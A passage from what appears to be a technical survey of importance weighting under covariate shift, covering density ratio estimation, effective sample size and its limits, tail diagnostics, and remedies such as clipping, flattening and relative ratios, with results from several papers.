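Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues introduced KLIEP in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, where they compared several of these methods on nine standard datasets with 7 to 21 input dimensions. They used 100 old examples and 500 new ones, made small values of one feature rarer in the new data, and repeated each run 100 times. The table gives the average error on new data, scaled so that the error from unweighted training is 1.

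| Source of the weights | Average error |
|---|---|
| No weights | 1.00 |
| KLIEP | 0.94 |
| Kernel mean matching, three bump widths | 1.00, 0.98, 1.20 |
| Classifier | 1.06 |
| Separate density estimates | 1.07 |

The best method reduced the error by only 6 percent, and several made it worse than using no weights. The shift was fairly mild, so there was little to gain, but the results show that poorly estimated weights can add more error than the bias they are supposed to remove.

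In another experiment, Sugiyama and colleagues increased the number of dimensions from 1 to 20. The old inputs followed a standard normal distribution, and the new ones followed the same distribution shifted by 1 along one axis. The error from separate density estimates rose sharply with the dimension, while the direct methods did better when their bump widths were suitable. KLIEP also beat the classifier, but this result may understate what the classifier method can do. The true ratio here is exp(x₁ - ½), where x₁ is the shifted coordinate. A plain logistic regression on the raw inputs can represent this exactly, but the classifier used Gaussian bumps instead.

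Direct estimation also has trouble when the two distributions barely overlap. A classifier can then separate the samples almost perfectly, and the data provide little evidence of whether a weight should be a thousand or a million. Kimura and Hino describe a remedy from 2020 called telescoping, which builds a chain of intermediate datasets and multiplies the ratios between neighbours. Take two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 4. At x = 4 the ratio is about 3,000. With three more distributions centred on 1, 2 and 3, it becomes the product of four ratios of about 33, 12, 4.5 and 1.6. Another approach first uses an invertible network to map both samples into a space where they lie closer together, which leaves the true ratio unchanged. Neither method adds old examples where they are missing. Of 1,000 old inputs centred on 0, on average only 0.03 lie above 4, so there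 would usually be no examples there to weight, even with a perfect estimate of the ratio.

### Ratios with no upper limit

Most theory about estimated weights assumes that the ratio is bounded. This assumption fails even in simple cases. If the old inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the new ones have density -log x, the ratio grows without limit as x approaches 0. Standard kernel methods can't represent such a function, because every function in their family is bounded.

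In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) get around this problem in three steps. They first estimate the relative ratio, which compares p with a mixture of p and q instead of with q alone. For an equal mixture, the relative ratio is 2w/(w + 1), which never exceeds 2. They then cap the estimate slightly below its maximum and convert it back to an ordinary ratio. The cap matters because the conversion magnifies errors near the maximum. For example, a relative ratio of 1.990 corresponds to a weight of 199, and one of 1.995 to a weight of 399.

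The estimated ratio provably converges to the true one as the sample grows if the cap rises at the right speed, the relative ratio is smooth enough, and some moment of the ratio above the fourth is finite. The proof that the final regression learns at close to the best possible rate relies on the further assumptions that all moments are finite and unlabelled inputs are plentiful. In the least smooth case covered, the number of unlabelled inputs has to grow as the square of the number of labelled examples. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled examples would require about a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution. Smoother ratios require fewer.

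The paper contains no experiments. Its theorems assume that the kernel family contains the true regression function, so they don't cover misspecified models, for which the case for weighting is strongest. Liu and colleagues leave misspecified models as an open question.

### Weighting in a learned feature space

An exact ratio reflects every difference between the old and new inputs, including those unrelated to the output. If the motorway drivers in the stopping-distance example also tend to drive cars of a different colour, the weights will depend on colour, which adds variance without correcting any bias.

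Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, calculate how much irrelevant features increase the error of ordinary weighting in a simple model. In the old data, each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and only one affects a yes-or-no output. In the new data, feature j has density 1 + τⱼ(2x - 1), so τⱼ measures how far it has shifted. The predictor is deliberately crude and gives the same probability for every input. In large samples, each irrelevant feature that shifts multiplies the excess error of ordinary weighting by 1 + τⱼ²/3. When τⱼ = 0.5, one such feature increases the excess error by about 8 percent, and 20 make it about five times as large. Leaving out the weights doesn't solve the problem if the relevant feature has shifted too, because the unweighted predictor then has an error that remains even in large samples.

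The method first trains a network on labelled old data to extract a short list of features. A classifier then estimates the ratio between the old and new distributions of those features. Finally, the method trains a predictor on the features, using the estimated ratios as weights. If the features keep everything in x that is relevant to y, the importance-weighting identity still holds. Each new weight is the average of the original weights over all old inputs with the same features, so variation due to details the features omit, such as car colour, averages out.

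In theory, the new method can need far less data than ordinary weighting. If the functions are equally smooth and the samples are similar in size, the bound on the excess error shrinks as n^(-β/(2β + k)), apart from logarithmic factors. β measures smoothness, and k is the number of raw inputs for ordinary weighting or the number of learned features for the new method. With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data for 5 learned features and about 4.5 quadrillion times as much for 100 raw inputs. These are upper bounds, so the real difference may be smaller.

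Jiao and colleagues tested four variants on two synthetic and four real datasets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new data, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Learned features, weights from features | Learned features, weights from raw inputs | Learned features, no weights | Raw inputs, weights from raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (synthetic) | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
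| Moon (synthetic) | 91.1 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Blood | 74.4 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 50.6 |
| Breast cancer | 92.2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Haberman | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Office-Caltech (images) | 68.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 37.0 |

The new method did best on all six datasets, and most of the improvement over the last column came from the learned features. Weights from raw inputs added little on most datasets and lowered accuracy on Moon. Unlike the theory, the experiments used flattened weights (raised to a power of at most 1), which generally brings back some bias.

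The advantage largely disappeared when the image network was pretrained on a large collection of other images. Without pretraining, the method scored 76.6 percent on one group of images and unweighted training scored 59.2. With pretraining, the method scored 85.9 and unweighted training scored 95.8. The method also scored lower than unweighted training on two of the other three groups. Jiao and colleagues point out that the differences between these groups may not be pure covariate shift.

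Learning the features from old data only may be a weakness. A network trained on city driving might drop brake temperature, which hardly matters at 40 km/h but could matter a great deal at 120. Cars with the same learned features would then have different stopping distances on the motorway, so the relation between features and output would differ between the old and new data. Jiao and colleagues include a term for this kind of mismatch in their general error bound but did not measure it in the image experiments.

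## Effective sample size as a measure of usable data

Importance weighting makes old examples represent the new distribution, but the result then depends mostly on the few examples with large weights. The effective sample size, or ESS, expresses this loss as a number of examples:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The ESS is n when all n weights are equal, and close to 1 when one weight is much larger than all the others combined. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change the ESS, so the formula also works for weights that are correct only up to a constant factor.

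Survey statisticians know the formula for effective sample size from Leslie Kish's 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. Augustine Kong derived most of it for importance sampling in a 1992 technical report.

In the three-value example, a typical sample of ten old examples has six at x = 0, three at x = 1 and one at x = 2. With weights of 1/6, 1 and 6, the sum is 10 and the sum of squares is 39.2, so the ESS is 100/39.2, or about 2.6 examples. In large samples, the ESS is also about 25.5 percent of the sample size. If the old probabilities were 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, the weight at x = 2 would be 60 and the ESS would fall to 2.8 percent of the sample size, or about 28 for a thousand old examples.

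### Where the formula comes from

The formula follows quickly if we treat the weights as fixed numbers and suppose that each example contributes an independent value with variance σ². The weighted average then has variance σ² · Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)² = σ²/ESS, which is the variance of an ordinary average of ESS such values. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, credit this argument to Owen's textbook but call it far from realistic for importance sampling, where the weights are random and depend on the same x as the values they multiply.

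The fuller derivation starts from a definition. Let h(x) be the quantity to average, such as a model's loss, and let I be its true average under the new distribution p. The true ESS compares two ways of estimating I:

true ESS = n · Var(plain average of n new examples) / Var(weighted average of n old examples).

Getting from here to the formula takes four approximations.

1. Ignore bias. The self-normalised average is slightly biased, so a fair comparison would use its mean squared error. Using the variance instead makes the ESS too high, mainly in small samples.
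2. Approximate the variance of a ratio. The self-normalised average divides one random sum by another. A Taylor approximation called the delta method gives its variance as E_p[w · (h - I)²]/n.
3. Separate the weights from h, by replacing E_p[w · (h - I)²] with E_p[w] · Var_p(h). This is exact only if, under p, the weights are uncorrelated with the squared deviations of h. The variance of h then cancels, which leaves n/E_p[w]. Since E_p[w] = E_q[w²], this equals n/(1 + Var_q(w)).
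4. Replace the averages of w and w² under q with averages over the sample. The result is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ².

Kong's report stops after the third step, and a 1994 paper by Kong and two colleagues conceded that the error in that step might not be negligible. Elvira and two colleagues looked for a published version of the fourth step and found only a 2010 blog post by one of them, Robert. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) follows the same steps, dropping h on the grounds that it differs between applications and its variance is usually unknown.

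The third step can be badly wrong. The table shows the true ESS in large samples for several quantities in the three-value example, as a percentage of n. The formula gives 25.5 percent for all of them.

| Quantity to average over new cases | True ESS |
|---|---|
| A loss of 1 at x = 0 and 0 elsewhere | 171% |
| Squared error of the line fitted to old data | 41% |
| A loss of 1 at x = 2 and 0 elsewhere | 35% |
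| Random noise, equally large at every x | 25.5% |
| Random noise at x = 2 only | 17% |

In the first row, 100 old examples are worth 171 new ones because x = 0, where the loss occurs, is six times as common in the old data. The formula cannot give this result because its value never exceeds n.

Elvira and colleagues found that the formula can overstate or understate the ESS when the goal is to estimate the mean of a standard normal distribution. If the old data are normal with standard deviation 1 but centred on 2, the formula gives an ESS of 1.8 percent of the actual sample size in large samples, while the true figure is 0.4 percent. If the old data are centred correctly but have a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives 66 percent and the true figure is 116 percent. So a low ESS does not prove that the old data are useless for a particular purpose, although people often interpret it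 that way.

### Buffers filled by several policies

The derivation also assumes that the examples are independent and come from a single old distribution. A replay buffer violates both assumptions, because consecutive steps resemble each other and the data come from many policies.

When the buffer contains data from several old policies, there is more than one valid way to calculate the weights. Suppose that half the buffer comes from policy A, which takes a certain action with probability 0.01, and half from policy B, which takes it with probability 0.5. The new policy also takes it with probability 0.5, and only one other action is available. If each example's weight uses the probability under the policy that produced it, examples of the action from A get a weight of 50, and the ESS is about 8 percent of the buffer. If every weight instead uses the blend of the two policies, under which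 the action has probability 0.255, the largest weight is about 2 and the ESS of the same data is 76 percent. Elvira and colleagues cite their own earlier proof that weights based on the blend always perform better when each old distribution supplies a fixed number of examples.

Even with those weights, the formula can understate the benefit. In one of their examples, three old distributions together match the new one exactly, so every weight is 1. Taking a fixed number of samples from each gave a true ESS about seven times the formula's value, because the number from each distribution no longer varied by chance.

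### Divergence and dimension

As the sample grows, the fraction ESS/n settles down to 1/E_q[w²]. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, proved this for any weights with a finite second moment and wrote the limit as

ESS/n → exp(-D₂(p‖q)), where D₂(p‖q) = log E_p[p(x)/q(x)].

D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2, a relative of the KL divergence that gives more influence to large ratios. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, whereas D₂ takes the logarithm of the average. The second is never smaller (Jensen's inequality), so

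exp(-D₂(p‖q)) ≤ exp(-KL(p‖q)).

In the three-value example, the KL divergence is 0.90, which limits the usable fraction of the data to 41 percent. The actual fraction is 25.5 percent. With a KL divergence of 5, at most 0.7 percent of the data would be usable.

However, a small KL divergence does not guarantee a high ESS. Suppose one kind of input makes up 1 percent of the new data but only one in a million of the old inputs, and everything else keeps its relative frequency. The KL divergence is only 0.08, which allows an ESS of up to 92 percent, but the actual ESS is 1 percent.

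Small shifts in many coordinates can also greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose the old inputs have d independent standard normal coordinates, and each is shifted by λ in the new data. Maia Polo and Vicente show that D₂ = dλ², so the usable fraction of the data is exp(-dλ²). For a shift of 0.5, this fraction is 78 percent with one coordinate, 29 percent with five and 0.7 percent with 20. The fractions for successive decisions in a rollout also multiply. In the maze, where the old policy turns right with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.9, the usable fraction is 61 percent after one fork and 8 percent after five.

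Maia Polo and Vicente also proved that adding a feature never increases the limiting fraction. The fraction stays the same if the feature's distribution, given the other features, is the same in the old and new data. Higher dimension is therefore harmful only to the extent that the extra features shift in this way.

### Does a low ESS make models worse?

Maia Polo and Vicente connected the ESS to prediction by rewriting a 2010 bound on the error of weighted models, showing that the bound is proportional to 1/√(ESS/n). They also ran a simulation with shifted normal inputs, in which the output depended only on the first coordinate. They trained decision trees on a million examples with the correct weights. As they added irrelevant coordinates, the ESS fell and the error on new data rose, even though decision trees are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant inputs. Weighting by the first coordinate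 alone would have kept the ESS from falling.

They also tested whether selecting features helps on ten real datasets with up to 8,000 examples each. They added columns of random noise to most of the datasets to bring them to at least 32 features. Then they split each dataset along a random direction, so that old and new inputs differed and the ESS was below 1 percent. With about 4,000 old examples, that means fewer than 40 effective ones. Their selection method picked features that carried information about the output, stopping at 15 features or when another added less than 1 percent.

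The table averages their results over the ten datasets, scaled so that training on all features without weights has an error of 1.

| Training method | Predicting a number | Predicting one of two classes |
|---|---|---|
| All features, no weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All features, true weights | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| All features, estimated weights | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Selected features, estimated weights | 0.92 | 0.95 |

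True weights made the predictions worse on 19 of the 20 tasks, which is strong evidence that weighting can fail even when the weights have no error. Estimated weights did less harm, probably because the estimation method smoothed out some of the extreme values.

The evidence for feature selection is weaker. Maia Polo and Vicente did not train a model on the selected features without weights, so part of the improvement may have come from removing noise. Their test cases also favoured any successful correction, because from 7,200 simulated splits they kept those where a tree trained on new data had the largest advantage over one trained on old data. They acknowledge that dropping a feature that the output depends on can break the covariate shift assumption.

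### What the sample does not contain

The ESS is most misleading when the old data contain no examples from a region that is important in the new data. Suppose that half of the new inputs lie in a region that contains only one in 10,000 old inputs. The weight is 5,000 inside the region and about 0.5 outside it, so the true ESS is 0.04 percent of the sample size. But about 90 percent of samples of 1,000 old examples contain nothing from the region. All the weights in those samples are equal, so the formula gives an ESS of 1,000, or 100 percent. If a sample contains one example from the region, the ESS drops to 1.2.

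In the samples that miss the region, the mean weight is 0.5 instead of 1, which is a warning sign. The ESS does not reflect this because rescaling the weights leaves it unchanged, so anyone who knows the exact ratios should also check their mean. This check is impossible when the weights are correct only up to a constant factor.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the three-value example. A sample with seven examples at x = 0 and three at x = 1 has an ESS of 5.4, about twice that of the typical sample of ten, even though it has no examples at x = 2, where 60 percent of the new cases lie.

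Elvira and colleagues describe two related problems. The first arises when a program draws 1,000 examples with replacement from ten weighted ones, in proportion to their weights, and then weights the draws equally. The formula gives an ESS of 1,000, although there are at most ten different examples. The second is that n examples may be too few to estimate the probability of a rare event, even when the old and new distributions are identical and the ESS is rightly n. A standard normal variable is more than 4 away from zero about six times in 100,000, so a sample of 1,000 will usually contain no such value and give an estimate of zero for that probability.

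### The tail of the weights

The ESS is never below 1, even when the weighted average has infinite variance and the true ESS is therefore 0. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, proposed a check for this problem. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest weights in the sample (the top 95 or so out of 1,000). Its shape parameter, k, measures how slowly large weights become rare. The variance is finite if k is below 1/2, and the mean is finite if k is below 1. From theory and simulations, they give this guide:

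| Estimated k | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Ordinary weighting is very stable |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Finite variance, but the error of ordinary weighting grows a lot near 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | Infinite variance, but usable results after smoothing the largest weights |
| 0.7 to 1 | Convergence too slow to be practical, and unreliable error estimates |
| 1 or more | Hardly any convergence, and possibly a large bias |

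Ordinary distributions can produce weights with infinite variance. If the old and new inputs both have exponential distributions and the new mean is three times the old one, k is 2/3. In simulations of such a case, Vehtari and colleagues found that the average weight still made big jumps after 100,000 draws. The ESS grows only in proportion to n^(2/3), so a thousand times as much data gives about a hundred times the ESS. The ESS as a percentage of n therefore falls as the dataset grows, and no single percentage describes the shift.

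To account for the quantity of interest, Vehtari and colleagues recommend also fitting the tail of the products h(x) · w(x), and Elvira and colleagues propose calculating the ESS from |h(x)| · w(x). Neither method helps when the sample has missed a region entirely. In the example with half of the new inputs in a rare region, all the weights are identical in nine samples out of ten, and there is no tail to fit.

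### How many old examples are enough

In *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (2018), Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis proved that an accurate weighted average takes roughly exp(KL(p‖q)) old examples, provided that log w is usually close to its mean, KL(p‖q), for inputs from the new distribution. The estimate is likely to be close with many more examples than this, but can be badly wrong with many fewer.

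The value exp(KL) is often much smaller than exp(D₂), the number of old examples that the ESS formula equates with a single new one. For the normal distributions with 20 shifted coordinates, exp(KL) is about 12 and exp(D₂) is about 148. However, exp(KL) is only a rough estimate of the number of old examples required. The standard deviation of log w is 2.2 in this case, and allowing for two standard deviations raises the requirement from 12 to about 1,100.

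The condition on log w matters even more when a region is rare in the old data. If half of the new inputs fall in a region that contains only one in 10,000 old inputs, exp(KL) is only 50, but log w is either about 8.5 or about -0.7, never near its mean of 3.9. Fifty old examples would almost certainly include none from the region, and getting a few would take tens of thousands.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging convergence by the variance estimated from the sample, which can be small even when the estimate is far off. They suggest monitoring the largest weight's share of the total instead.

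### A stroke registry with 94 effective patients

A recent medical study shows how small the ESS can get. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to train treatment policies by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from existing records without trying new actions. The policies chose among six drug strategies, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. To estimate how patients would do under a new policy, Rhee weighted each patient by the product of two ratios, one for each decision. Each ratio is the new policy's probability of choosing the treatment the patient received, divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it.

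For one policy, the ESS was 93.6 patients, or 0.21 percent of the total. Rhee attributed this mainly to anticoagulants without a statin, which doctors prescribed to 2.5 percent of patients. The policy recommended this treatment much more often for patients with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Rhee concluded that importance sampling was unusable and relied mainly on a fitted model of future reward.

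That conclusion seems right, but the weights look wrong. The largest was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The new policy's probabilities can't exceed 1, so the estimated probabilities of doctors choosing the treatments they actually gave that patient must have averaged about 3 in 100 million or less per decision. Yet even the rarest of the six strategies accounted for 1.7 percent of prescriptions.

The mean weight gives a second check. The sum of the weights is at least the largest weight times the square root of the ESS, so if Rhee's two figures describe the same weights, without any rescaling, the mean is at least 2 × 10¹¹. Correct weights have an expected value of 1, and the chance that they would produce a sample mean this high is less than one in 100 billion. The 93.6 therefore probably reflects errors in the estimated probabilities as well as real differences between the policy and the doctors.

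Much smaller errors can also do harm. In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2008) simulated surveys in which half the people did not respond, and weighted those who did by the inverse of their estimated probability of responding. With a correct model of who responds, the root-mean-square error fell from 3.9 to 1.8 as the sample grew from 200 to 1,000 people. With a slightly wrong model that would have looked fine to an analyst, the error rose from 8.4 to 12.1, partly because of a few very large weights.

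Rhee calls an ESS of at least 10 percent a commonly recommended threshold for reliable importance sampling and cites Kang and Schafer as the source, but their article mentions neither effective sample size nor a 10 percent threshold. They warn against extreme weights only in general terms. Their rule of thumb is that confidence intervals start to become unreliable when an estimate's bias exceeds about 40 percent of its standard deviation.

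The 10 percent threshold doesn't follow from the derivation of the ESS either. A percentage measures how badly the old and new distributions match, but the precision of an estimate depends on the number of effective examples. Another of Rhee's policies failed the test with an ESS of 2.5 percent, or about 1,100 effective patients, while a study of 200 patients with an ESS of 10 percent would pass with 20. The choice of threshold also matters outside medicine, since some methods for training language models on stale samples use the ESS to adjust their updates.

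## Large weights, their causes and their limits

A low effective sample size is a sign that a few large weights dominate. This can happen because the old data contain nothing from an important region, because the weights have infinite variance, or because the variance is finite but too large for the number of examples. Most remedies make the weights more equal, which reduces the variance and adds some bias.

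### No old examples to weight

Weighting cannot help in a region with no old examples, whether the old distribution gives the region zero probability or the sample happens to miss it. Suppose a region has probability 1 in 1,000 under the old distribution and 1 in 10 under the new one. About 37 percent of samples of 1,000 old examples contain no examples from it. If the reward is zero everywhere else and either +1 or -1 in this region, the true average under the new distribution is +0.1 or -0.1, but these samples look the same in both cases. Any estimate from them is therefore off by at least 0.1 in at least one of the two cases.

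Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, use this argument to prove a limit that applies to every estimator, weighted or not. For some pair of distributions, the error is at least

(F/√6) · √(E_q[w²] · log(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least δ. Here F is the largest absolute value of the quantity to average. The result needs δ below 1/4, E_q[w²] of at least 3, and n of at least log(1/δ). Only outside knowledge can get around it, such as a model that happens to extrapolate correctly.

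### Weights with infinite variance

Overlap alone is not enough. If the new distribution has heavier tails than the old one, the weights can grow so fast towards the edges that their variance is infinite. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, work this out for two normal distributions with standard deviations σ_old and σ_new. The second moment of the weights, E_q[w²], is the integral of p²/q. Far from the centre, p²/q behaves like

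exp(-x² · [1/σ_new² - 1/(2σ_old²)]),

which shrinks only if the bracket is positive. The variance is therefore finite only if σ_old > σ_new/√2, or about 0.71 σ_new. With equal centres, the second moment is 1.6 when the ratio σ_old/σ_new is 0.75 and 5.6 when it is 0.71. A little below that it is infinite.

They tested both sides of this threshold. The old inputs came from two round clusters in the plane, centred on (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the new inputs from clusters centred on (0, 0) and (0, 2). Points within distance 1 of the origin were positive and all others negative. The model family contained only straight lines that touch this circle, so every model was wrong somewhere and the best choice depended on where the inputs fell. With a ratio of 0.75, the error of weighted training fell quickly as the sample grew. With a ratio of 0.3, it was still close to 50 percent at 5,000 examples and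 varied a lot over the 40 runs. (The paper prints the ratio both ways up, but its analysis shows that it is old over new.)

The tail measure k is consistent with these results. For normal distributions, k equals 1 - (σ_old/σ_new)², which is 0.44 when σ_old/σ_new is 0.75 and 0.91 when it is 0.3. According to Vehtari and colleagues' guide, convergence at 0.91 is too slow to be practical.

A more extreme example has both distributions centred on 0, with σ_old = 1 and σ_new = 10. Weighting is unreliable here, although the case looks easy, as Cortes and colleagues note, because the old data come from the middle of the new distribution. The farthest of 5,000 old points typically lies about 3.8 from the centre and has about a thousand times the weight of a typical point, yet about 70 percent of the new inputs lie even farther out. A few extreme points therefore have to represent most of the new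 distribution, and the labels they happen to have largely determine which model is chosen.

### Finite variance, but too few examples

If both distributions have standard deviation 1, the variance of the weights is finite however far apart the centres are, but it can be far too large for any realistic sample. With centres 6 apart, E_q[w²] is e³⁶, or about 4 million billion. The largest of 1,000 old inputs is typically about 3.2, with a weight of about 3, and almost all the other weights are close to zero. The average weight is then below 0.01, when its expected value is 1.

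Cortes and colleagues point out that, as a result, the weighted estimates of the probabilities of any event and its complement are both close to zero. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the two estimates add up to 1, but the largest weight then usually dominates the result.

Weights with no upper limit can also be harmless. The blog post *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two normal distributions whose centres differ by 0.05. Their ratio, which is the weight, has no maximum, but it reaches 2 only about 14 standard deviations out, where practically no data fall. The second moment of the weights is 1.0025, so weighting adds almost no variance.

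### What the error bounds guarantee

The main results of Cortes and colleagues concern weights that are known exactly and losses between 0 and 1. If no weight exceeds M, then for a fixed model, with probability at least 1 - δ,

new loss ≤ weighted old loss + 2M · log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 · E_q[w²] · log(1/δ)/n).

The largest weight appears only in the term that shrinks as 1/n, so in large samples the second moment of the weights matters more. In the original three-value example, where M is 6 and E_q[w²] is 3.9, the margin for 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 is 0.17. Without shift it would be 0.08. If the margin must hold for every model in a set of 100 candidates, log(100) is added to log(1/δ), which raises the margin from 0.17 to 0.27.

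If the weights are unbounded but have a finite second moment, a bound still holds for all models in a family at once:

new loss ≤ weighted old loss + 2^(5/4) · √E_q[w²] · [(d · log(2en/d) + log(4/δ))/n]^(3/8),

where d measures the complexity of the family. The margin shrinks roughly as n^(-3/8) instead of n^(-1/2), so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of 4. The slower rate mostly comes from a simplification. The blog post traces it to a step in which Cortes and colleagues replace a logarithmic factor with a power to make the formula readable, and they mention themselves that a more precise version converges faster.

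They also prove a lower bound. Suppose the weights are bounded, their variance is at least M²/n, and the family contains a model that is wrong on every input. Then, with at least a small constant probability, the weighted loss of some model in the family differs from its true loss by at least √((E_q[w²] - 1)/(4n)). For the always-wrong model, the weighted loss is the average weight, which fluctuates around 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights would make the estimate for that model exact, so the result is weaker evidence against weighting than it appears.

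Even with this division, a weighted average can be accurate most of the time and occasionally very wrong. Metelli and colleagues show that, for some distributions, the error exceeded with probability δ grows as 1/√δ for both the ordinary and the self-normalised average, while the lower limit for any estimator grows only as √log(1/δ). For an error exceeded once in 10,000 samples, these factors are 100 and about 3.

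### Clipping

Clipping replaces w with min(w, B) for some cap B of at least 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, the unnormalised weighted average is then too low by at most

E_q[max(w - B, 0)] = 1 - E_q[min(w, B)],

and its variance is at most B/n, even if the original variance was infinite.

In the version of the three-value example where x = 2 makes up 1 percent of the old data and 60 percent of the new, its weight is 60. A model with a loss of 1 at x = 2 and 0 elsewhere then has a true loss of 0.60 on the new data. The table shows the estimated loss's root-mean-square error, which combines bias and variance.

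| Cap | Bias | Error, 100 old examples | Error, 1,000 | Error, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 55 | -0.05 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 30 | -0.30 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 6 | -0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The best cap is about 30 for 100 examples, 55 for 1,000 and 59 for 10,000. A fixed cap leaves a bias that more data does not remove.

*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) estimates the maximum bias from old inputs alone, as 1 minus the average clipped weight. Like the mean weight, this estimate gives a warning when the sample misses an important region.

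They also give an example in which huge weights hardly matter. The old inputs are spread evenly over a large cube, and 5 percent of the new inputs come from a tiny cube inside it. If the tiny cube takes up a millionth of the large cube's volume, the weight there is about 50,000 and the ESS is 0.04 percent of the sample size. Yet capping the weights at 10 changes the average loss by at most 0.05, because only 5 percent of the new data are affected.

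Wang and Goel apply clipping to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. Clipped weights can make the sets too small, so they raise the target probability slightly, by an amount estimated from the data. In tests on synthetic data and wildlife-camera images, coverage was more stable than with ordinary weights. When the ratio is unknown, they fit a capped ratio directly instead of capping an estimate afterward. This gives provable guarantees but can make the fitting problem much harder to solve. They warn that cross-validation is unreliable for choosing the cap B, because the score becomes very noisy when B is large.

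Clipping doesn't always help. When Cortes and colleagues tried it in their experiment with the ratio 0.75, it made no difference until they clipped the largest 1 percent of the weights, and then the error went up. Their explanation is that large weights can be correct and necessary, so clipping should help less when the weights reflect a real difference between the distributions than when they come from estimation errors. This seems right, but they report the test only for the milder shift, where the variance was finite even without clipping.

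An alternative that did better in the same experiment sorts the old examples by weight, divides them into groups of equal size, and gives every example the average weight of its group. The number of groups determines the strength of the weighting, from none with a single group to full with one example per group. When this number was chosen by cross-validation, the error fell faster than with full weights. Unlike clipping, this method keeps the average weight unchanged.

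### Flattening

Flattening replaces each weight w with w^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. Since w^λ · q equals p^λ · q^(1-λ), the weighted data represent a distribution between the old one and the new one. For λ up to 1/2, the weights always have finite variance, because the second moment of √w is the average of w, which is 1.

In the original three-value example, raising the weights 1/6, 1 and 6 to the power of one half gives 0.41, 1 and 2.45. The ESS rises from 25.5 to 62 percent of the sample size, but the fitted line has the extra bias found earlier. Its error on new data was 0.22 instead of 0.16.

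The best power depends on the noise, the size of the shift and how wrong the model is, none of which the user knows. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit a linear model with each of 11 powers from 0 to 1 and combine the fits, using non-negative shares that add up to 1. They choose the shares that minimise the distance on new inputs between the combined fit and the fully weighted one, plus a penalty for variance. They use the fully weighted fit as the reference because it is nearly unbiased, though noisy.

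If the model is misspecified, the method's error on new data approaches that of the best possible combination as the samples grow. If the model is correct and the penalty increases with the sample size, nearly all the shares go to powers close to zero. Both results assume bounded ratios and sufficiently accurate estimates of them, so they don't cover weights with infinite variance.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on US birth records, predicting birth weights in 2024 from data for 2016. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded the best method's in the same run, averaged over 1,000 runs, in hundredths of a square kilogram.

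| Method | 50 old examples | 200 old examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average over powers | 1.03 | 0.051 |
| One power, chosen by weighted cross-validation | 1.10 | 0.070 |
| No weights | 1.12 | 0.088 |
| Weights clipped at the 90th percentile | 1.42 | 0.097 |
| Full weights | 1.42 | 0.099 |

Averaging did best at every sample size tested, and full weights did worst, with clipping only slightly better than full weights. But the differences are at most 0.004 square kilograms, which is small given that birth weights typically vary by about half a kilogram. This is better evidence against full weighting in small samples than for a large benefit from averaging.

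### Relative ratios

Liu and colleagues convert the relative ratio back to an ordinary one, which removes most of the bias but brings back the large weights. The relative ratio can also serve as a weight itself. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, define it as

p/(αp + (1 - α)q) = w/(αw + 1 - α),

where α is the new distribution's share of the mixture. It never exceeds 1/α. With α = 0.01, a weight of 60 becomes 38, and a weight of a million becomes just under 100. If these values serve as weights on old data, the effect is a smooth version of clipping. For a loss between 0 and 1, the results of Metelli and colleagues imply a bias of at most α · E_q[w²], and the variance is at most 1/(αn).

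The relative ratio is also easier to estimate. Yamada and colleagues used it to measure how far apart two distributions are, and proved that the main error term of their estimate grows with the largest value of the ratio. In their illustrations with 300 samples from each distribution, the ordinary ratio was unbounded when the old distribution was slightly narrower than the new one or had a slightly different centre, while the relative ratio stayed bounded. The estimates generally improved as α increased.

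Metelli and colleagues show that several of these remedies are special cases of one formula,

((1 - λ) · w^s + λ)^(1/s),

a generalised average of the weight and 1. When s is -1 it gives the relative ratio with α = λ. As s approaches 0 it gives w^(1-λ), which is flattening, and as s approaches minus infinity it gives clipping at 1. For negative s the corrected weights are bounded, while flattened weights can still grow without limit.

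They recommend an s of -1 or less. For s = -1 and a finite second moment, they set

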